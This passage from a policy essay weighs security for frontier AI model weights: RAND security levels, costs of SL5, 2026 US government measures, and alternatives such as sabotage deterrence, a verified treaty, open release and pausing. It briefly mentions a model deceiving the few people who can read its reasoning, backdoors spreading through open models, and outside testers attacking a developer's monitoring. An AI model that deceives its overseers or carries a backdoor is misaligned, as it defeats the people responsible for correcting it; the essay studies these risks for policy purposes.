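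Ladish notes that ordinary computers have become much harder to hack since 2000, because Microsoft, Google and Apple worked hard to secure them. Attackers kept up, but at much greater expense. They now need previously unknown flaws, which can cost millions of dollars to find and may become useless once a victim detects them. Attackers will care less about losing a flaw if AI makes new ones cheap to find, but they will have fewer to find if AI removes most of them from the software.

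Suppose a developer's software has 200 serious flaws. Without AI, an attacker finds 5 per cent of them and the developer finds none, so the attacker has ten to use. With AI, the attacker finds half of the flaws the developer hasn't fixed. If the developer has already found and fixed 90 per cent, 20 remain and the attacker still has ten to use. The developer must therefore fix more than 90 per cent to leave the attacker with fewer than before, and fixing 99 per cent would leave the attacker with one.

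The developer can do better by exposing less software. A small sealed system might have 20 serious flaws rather than 200, and after the developer fixed 99 per cent, the attacker would have an average of 0.1. From SL4 upwards, RAND recommends shrinking the exposed part of a system until people can check all of it. According to Nevo, leading AI companies' codebases can run to billions of lines, so they have a lot to cut.

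AI may help attackers more than defenders at first. Nevo thinks attackers will adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to test each change, get it approved and install it on important systems without breaking them. Rosen and Covino also expect defenders to adapt more slowly without sustained government support.

Fixing software also leaves other routes open. In 2022, a hacking group that Ladish describes as not far from a bunch of teenagers got into Nvidia by deceiving people and stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details. Better code also wouldn't stop a state from recruiting an employee or tampering with a shipment. AI monitoring might catch some insiders, but it would cover nearly everything staff do and would itself become an attractive target.

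AI is likely to make the software part of SL5 faster and cheaper, perhaps dramatically. It helps much less with construction, chip production and background checks, which already determine how long SL5 takes.

### What SL5 would cost

Ladish guesses that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, but says the estimate isn't well calibrated. Nevo puts the cost of full-scale secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars, though some of that money would buy computing that developers or the government would want anyway.

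Security measures may hurt a company more by slowing its research than through their financial cost. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would damage productivity, collaboration and culture. Some experts said the weights couldn't be secure unless only a few tens of people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

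Researchers can also refuse to work under such conditions. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The developers of the atomic bomb had no such competition for their staff. If a company's best people left for a less secure rival, it would lose part of its lead, and they would take some of its secrets with them.

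Suppose a company is three months ahead of an American competitor and diverts a third of its budget to security, leaving it with a third fewer chips for research. If its progress slows in proportion, it loses its lead in nine months. If its progress is instead proportional to the square root of the number of chips, the lead lasts about 16 months. In either case, the security may not be ready until after the company has lost its lead.

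Most of the benefit of security goes to people outside the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants hidden access in an AI system for use in a future war. In peacetime, the company's profits don't suffer. Suppose security costs a company $10 billion and lowers the chance of a theft by 40 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $15 billion and everyone else $200 billion, the spending saves the company $6 billion on average and everyone else $80 billion. A company that considers only its own finances won't spend the money, even though the country would gain far more than the security costs.

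Nevo and the SL5 Task Force try to avoid years of lost productivity by separating preparation from use. A developer would build the site, buy the right hardware and vet the staff early, but let researchers work normally until it needed SL5. However, it would then have to take the most disruptive step just when its models had become extremely valuable and competitors were close. Security staff often find that managers reject the strictest measure, adopt a weaker one and treat the two as equivalent. A developer should therefore decide in advance which model or test result will make it switch to SL5, and let an outsider check that it does so.

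### What the US government did in 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft, but most of it concerns computers that don't belong to AI developers. It directs agencies to strengthen government networks and set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. This should help AI developers indirectly, because they use much of the same software.

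The order also tells agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The access comes with conditions on security and insider risk. The order sets no standard for how developers protect their own weights, and states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

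The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a national security memorandum signed three days later, is more relevant. It gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint mock attacks, staff vetting, data centre security, and research that companies can't do alone. These match the main things developers say they lack.

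The memorandum also gives officials 90 days to draw up a computing roadmap, which should include high-security AI facilities. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes these as next-generation facilities for running future AI systems at scale. They are for national security agencies, so a developer couldn't assume it could train or study its own models there. They might still give builders and suppliers useful practice.

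Neither document requires a company to reach any security level. Companies can decline the help, and the incentive problem remains for any that decline. Rosen and Covino, writing while the White House was still considering its options, also recommended mainly voluntary measures. They wanted faster work on technical standards for secure AI data centres, a small pilot to test the feasibility and cost of running models securely, and an expansion of the National Security Agency's partnerships with industry. The memorandum's partnerships are close to the expansion they recommended, but neither document specifically orders the pilot.

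Ladish goes further and doubts that companies will reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. The government has the best attackers to test defences, can vet people more thoroughly, and can put armed guards at data centres. He still favours a partnership over a government takeover, because many of the best defenders work for technology companies, government pay and bureaucracy make them hard to recruit, and the government has failed to protect some of its own secrets. He also worries about giving any government exclusive control of such a powerful technology. He says he has no clear plan for a partnership.

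The memorandum's 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. If the partnerships began then and Nevo's estimate of two to three years is right, they could give developers the means to reach SL5 between late 2028 and late 2029. The partnerships would need money as well as agreements, and the memorandum makes the new facilities subject to funding from Congress.

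## Plans that rely less on secrecy, and what secrecy costs

A safety plan should, if possible, not depend on a protected lead. The American lead is only about seven months, SL5 security will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research, and a domestic competitor can overtake a developer even if spies have stolen nothing from it. A more robust plan would still do some good after a theft.

Governments could threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, or agree to stop development. Developers could give their models away, or hold back a dangerous capability until they can guard it. All of these plans need some security, though a few need much less than SL5.

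### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would start by spying on the rival's project and quietly corrupting its training runs. It could then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. The main activity they want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of building their successors.

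MAIM relies on attacking before the rival succeeds, rather than on retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They think AI projects are easy targets for now, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

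MAIM reverses the usual security advice. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that it would require security strong enough to keep a project's weights from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see the project's progress and sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this. They want protection against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, consider security against a superpower implausible, and advise states not to harden their data centres. The RAND level closest to the protection they want is SL3, which covers well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.

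SL3 may be too weak even for this purpose, because a rival state that can get in to watch can often take the weights too, and terrorists could then steal them from that state's servers. But sabotage and theft need different kinds of access, and a data centre that strictly limits outgoing data is still easy to bomb. States could therefore protect their weights well above SL3 and remain open to attack, as long as inspectors or agreed sensors showed each side what the other was doing.

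Critics doubt that the threat would work:

- The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives in loses its programme, which is also what happens if it is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined rival towards less risky methods and make it spend money on defences.
- David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years.
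- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is another sceptic. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a gap of months into an unbeatable one.

Rehman's objection is a good reason to doubt that MAIM would prevent superintelligence, but a threat that slowed everyone down by a year would still be valuable. Detection is a bigger problem, because rivals have to notice a recursion and act before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher suspect that each method of sabotage may stop working once the victim has seen it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence works only if the important parties already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make deterrence temporary.

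States may try sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it makes sense to set up hotlines and discuss red lines. But that possibility doesn't justify making Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the main plan.

### A verified agreement to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research, because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the limit in two years would achieve as much as one nine times as large today.

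Stolen weights could undermine such a treaty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains that most AI research done in secret now needs both experts and chips, but that once a model can do the research, only chips are needed. The research may not need many chips. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and the draft treaty lets anyone keep twice that much unmonitored. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more computing power.

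Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. Much of that drop would come from people's fear of prison and stigma, which has no effect on copies of a stolen model.

Theft also makes it harder to undo past progress. Barnett and Scher note that countries might have to delete models that can automate research and go back to weaker ones. Deletion achieves little if a thief already has a copy. Barnett and Scher want protection against states and treat SL5 as the target.

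The treaty would need less security if it came earlier. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, partly because nobody can reliably predict when one will appear. If the best existing models still couldn't do AI research alone, SL4 might be enough. Forecasters expect automated research as early as 2027, so governments may not have long to agree to a treaty while that is the case.

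Inspection creates another security problem. To check compliance, inspectors need to know which models, data and code a data centre is using, and a spy wants the same information. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Shows the most about what the chips are doing | Depends on suppliers that one side may not trust |
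| Taps on the cables between chips | Could work with existing chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Could work with existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Could start soon | People may lie successfully |
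| Ordinary spying | Needs no permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A tap that records everything passing between chips could also record the weights. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices and to analyse the recorded data on small computing clusters that both can guard. Scher suggests having an AI system review a developer's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules.

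Sealed hardware could also let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), researchers have nearly solved this in theory for basic tests, but existing chips may not be secure enough to resist attacks by states.

Nobody has yet built or properly tested much of this technology. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spying, which expose fewer secrets but may miss more violations.

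Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty's inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. A leaked training method does little harm while the treaty holds, because the treaty bars anyone from using it in a large training run. But if the treaty collapsed, the side that had learned more from inspections would have an advantage.

### Giving the models away

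Supporters of open release argue that secrecy is better at keeping models from the public than from spies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that foreign adversaries could easily steal closed models, so if all models were closed, a few large companies and those adversaries would have the best AI, while universities and small businesses would go without. Open weights also let anyone look for dangerous behaviour. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

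Zuckerberg was right about security, judging by how developers are protected in late 2026. But a state that steals weights has reason to keep them to itself, while a published model is available to every government and criminal group at once and can't be recalled. Release would immediately end a leader's planned pause, because its rivals would have the model too.

A leader could avoid this by publishing each model only after its nearest rival had built an equally good one. Publishing would then not reduce its lead over that rival, and everyone else would get the model about seven months late. People could still misuse the published models, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat releasing the weights of any model with dangerous virology skills as unacceptable, however old the model is.

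Publishing methods raises similar questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques applied after training are often cheap enough for a small team to use on a public model. They take no side on whether developers should share methods in general, which they call a highly contested question.

Open release needs the least secrecy of the alternatives, but a developer still has to keep the weights secret while it checks whether they are fit to publish. It also has to prevent tampering, since a backdoor in a popular open model would spread to everyone who downloaded it.

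### Waiting until security is ready

A developer can also refuse to build a model until it can protect the weights. It has to decide before training, because once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the model is never released.

Suppose again that a developer is nine months ahead and that a theft would leave it only two months for safety work. If it builds the model now with weak defences and a 60 per cent chance of theft, it gets an average of 4.8 months for safety work. If it waits for defences that cut the chance to 10 per cent, it loses a month of its lead for every month it waits. A three-month wait leaves an average of 5.6 months, and a four-month wait leaves 4.7.

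With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about four months. That could be enough time to finish work on SL4, but not to complete an SL5 programme that takes years. The calculation slightly understates the value of waiting, because the developer can use the time to do safety work on the models it already has.

Waiting has greater drawbacks if rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The best model would then belong to a developer that hadn't paused and might guard it less well. But Barnett and Scher think a domestic pause would be a clear and costly signal that the United States took the danger seriously, which could make an agreement more likely. A domestic pause is therefore better as a first step towards a treaty than as a plan in its own right.

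### What strong secrecy costs

Strong secrecy slows research and also makes mistakes harder to catch. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secretly building AI as good as the best humans at every mental task raises the risks of losing control and of concentrating power. If only a few dozen people can read a model's full reasoning, only those people can notice if it is deceiving them.

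Developers can partly solve this by bringing outside evaluators into the secure area, as Anthropic did when it let a METR staff member attack its monitoring. But the developer chooses the evaluators and is unlikely to choose its harshest critics.

Secrecy can also give very few people a lot of power. Scher and colleagues fear that one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, merging Western projects into one would concentrate power further, but the effect on security is unclear.

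Publishing the safety information that Toner lists would give outsiders some check on those people. Weak security doesn't give the public more power, because stolen weights go to foreign intelligence agencies. A treaty wouldn't remove the problem of concentrated power either. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can also centralise information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

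Finally, rivals may assume the worst about a project they can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja think an opaque, heavily defended race would invite panic and escalation. Barnett and Scher suggest early agreements not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. They also mention the Open Skies treaty, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory.

A government could similarly reveal where its data centres are and how many chips they hold without giving away any weights. This would reassure a rival only if the locations and chip counts did not look threatening.

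### Sharing safety methods but not capability methods

RAND recommends a security review of every paper at ISL4 and above, which slows the spread of safety findings. If reviews took three months, a finding made on the first day of a six-month pause would reach other developers halfway through the pause.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes publishing safety methods and keeping capability methods private. Interpretability tools, safety tests, monitoring systems and the results of mock attacks are easy to classify as safety work because they do little to make models more capable. For methods that improve both safety and capability, developers could leave out the details that improve capability, and sometimes accept a small loss.

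Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to publish safety methods while keeping capability advances secret. It makes models both better aligned and much more useful, so a developer couldn't have published the part that improves alignment and left out the part that makes models more useful.

A developer can roughly estimate how much of its lead it would lose by publishing a mixed method. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a method that makes training 10 per cent more efficient is worth about one month of progress, and one that doubles efficiency is worth about seven and a half. A developer with a seven-month lead could publish a few methods of the first kind and stay ahead, but publishing one of the second kind would erase its lead. The loss would be smaller if rivals were about to discover the method anyway.

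Publishing safety methods also has a benefit that plans based on a lead tend to overlook. If a rival steals the model or catches up, the world's safety depends partly on what that rival knows about controlling its AI, and the rival can't use methods the developer kept secret. Developers should therefore publish safety methods by default and require a specific reason to keep one secret.

### How much security each alternative needs

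| Alternative | Level for weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening sabotage | About SL3 | Hendrycks and colleagues ask for protection from terrorists and insiders; matching this to SL3 is a judgement |
| A halt before any model can automate AI research | About SL4 | Judgement |
| A halt after such a model exists | SL5 | Barnett and Scher treat SL5 as the target |
| Open release | About SL3 until publication, then protection against tampering only | Judgement |
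| Waiting until security is ready | SL3 or SL4 for existing models, and SL4 or SL5 before training the dangerous one | Judgement, based on the levels that Hobbhahn and Greenblatt set for such models |
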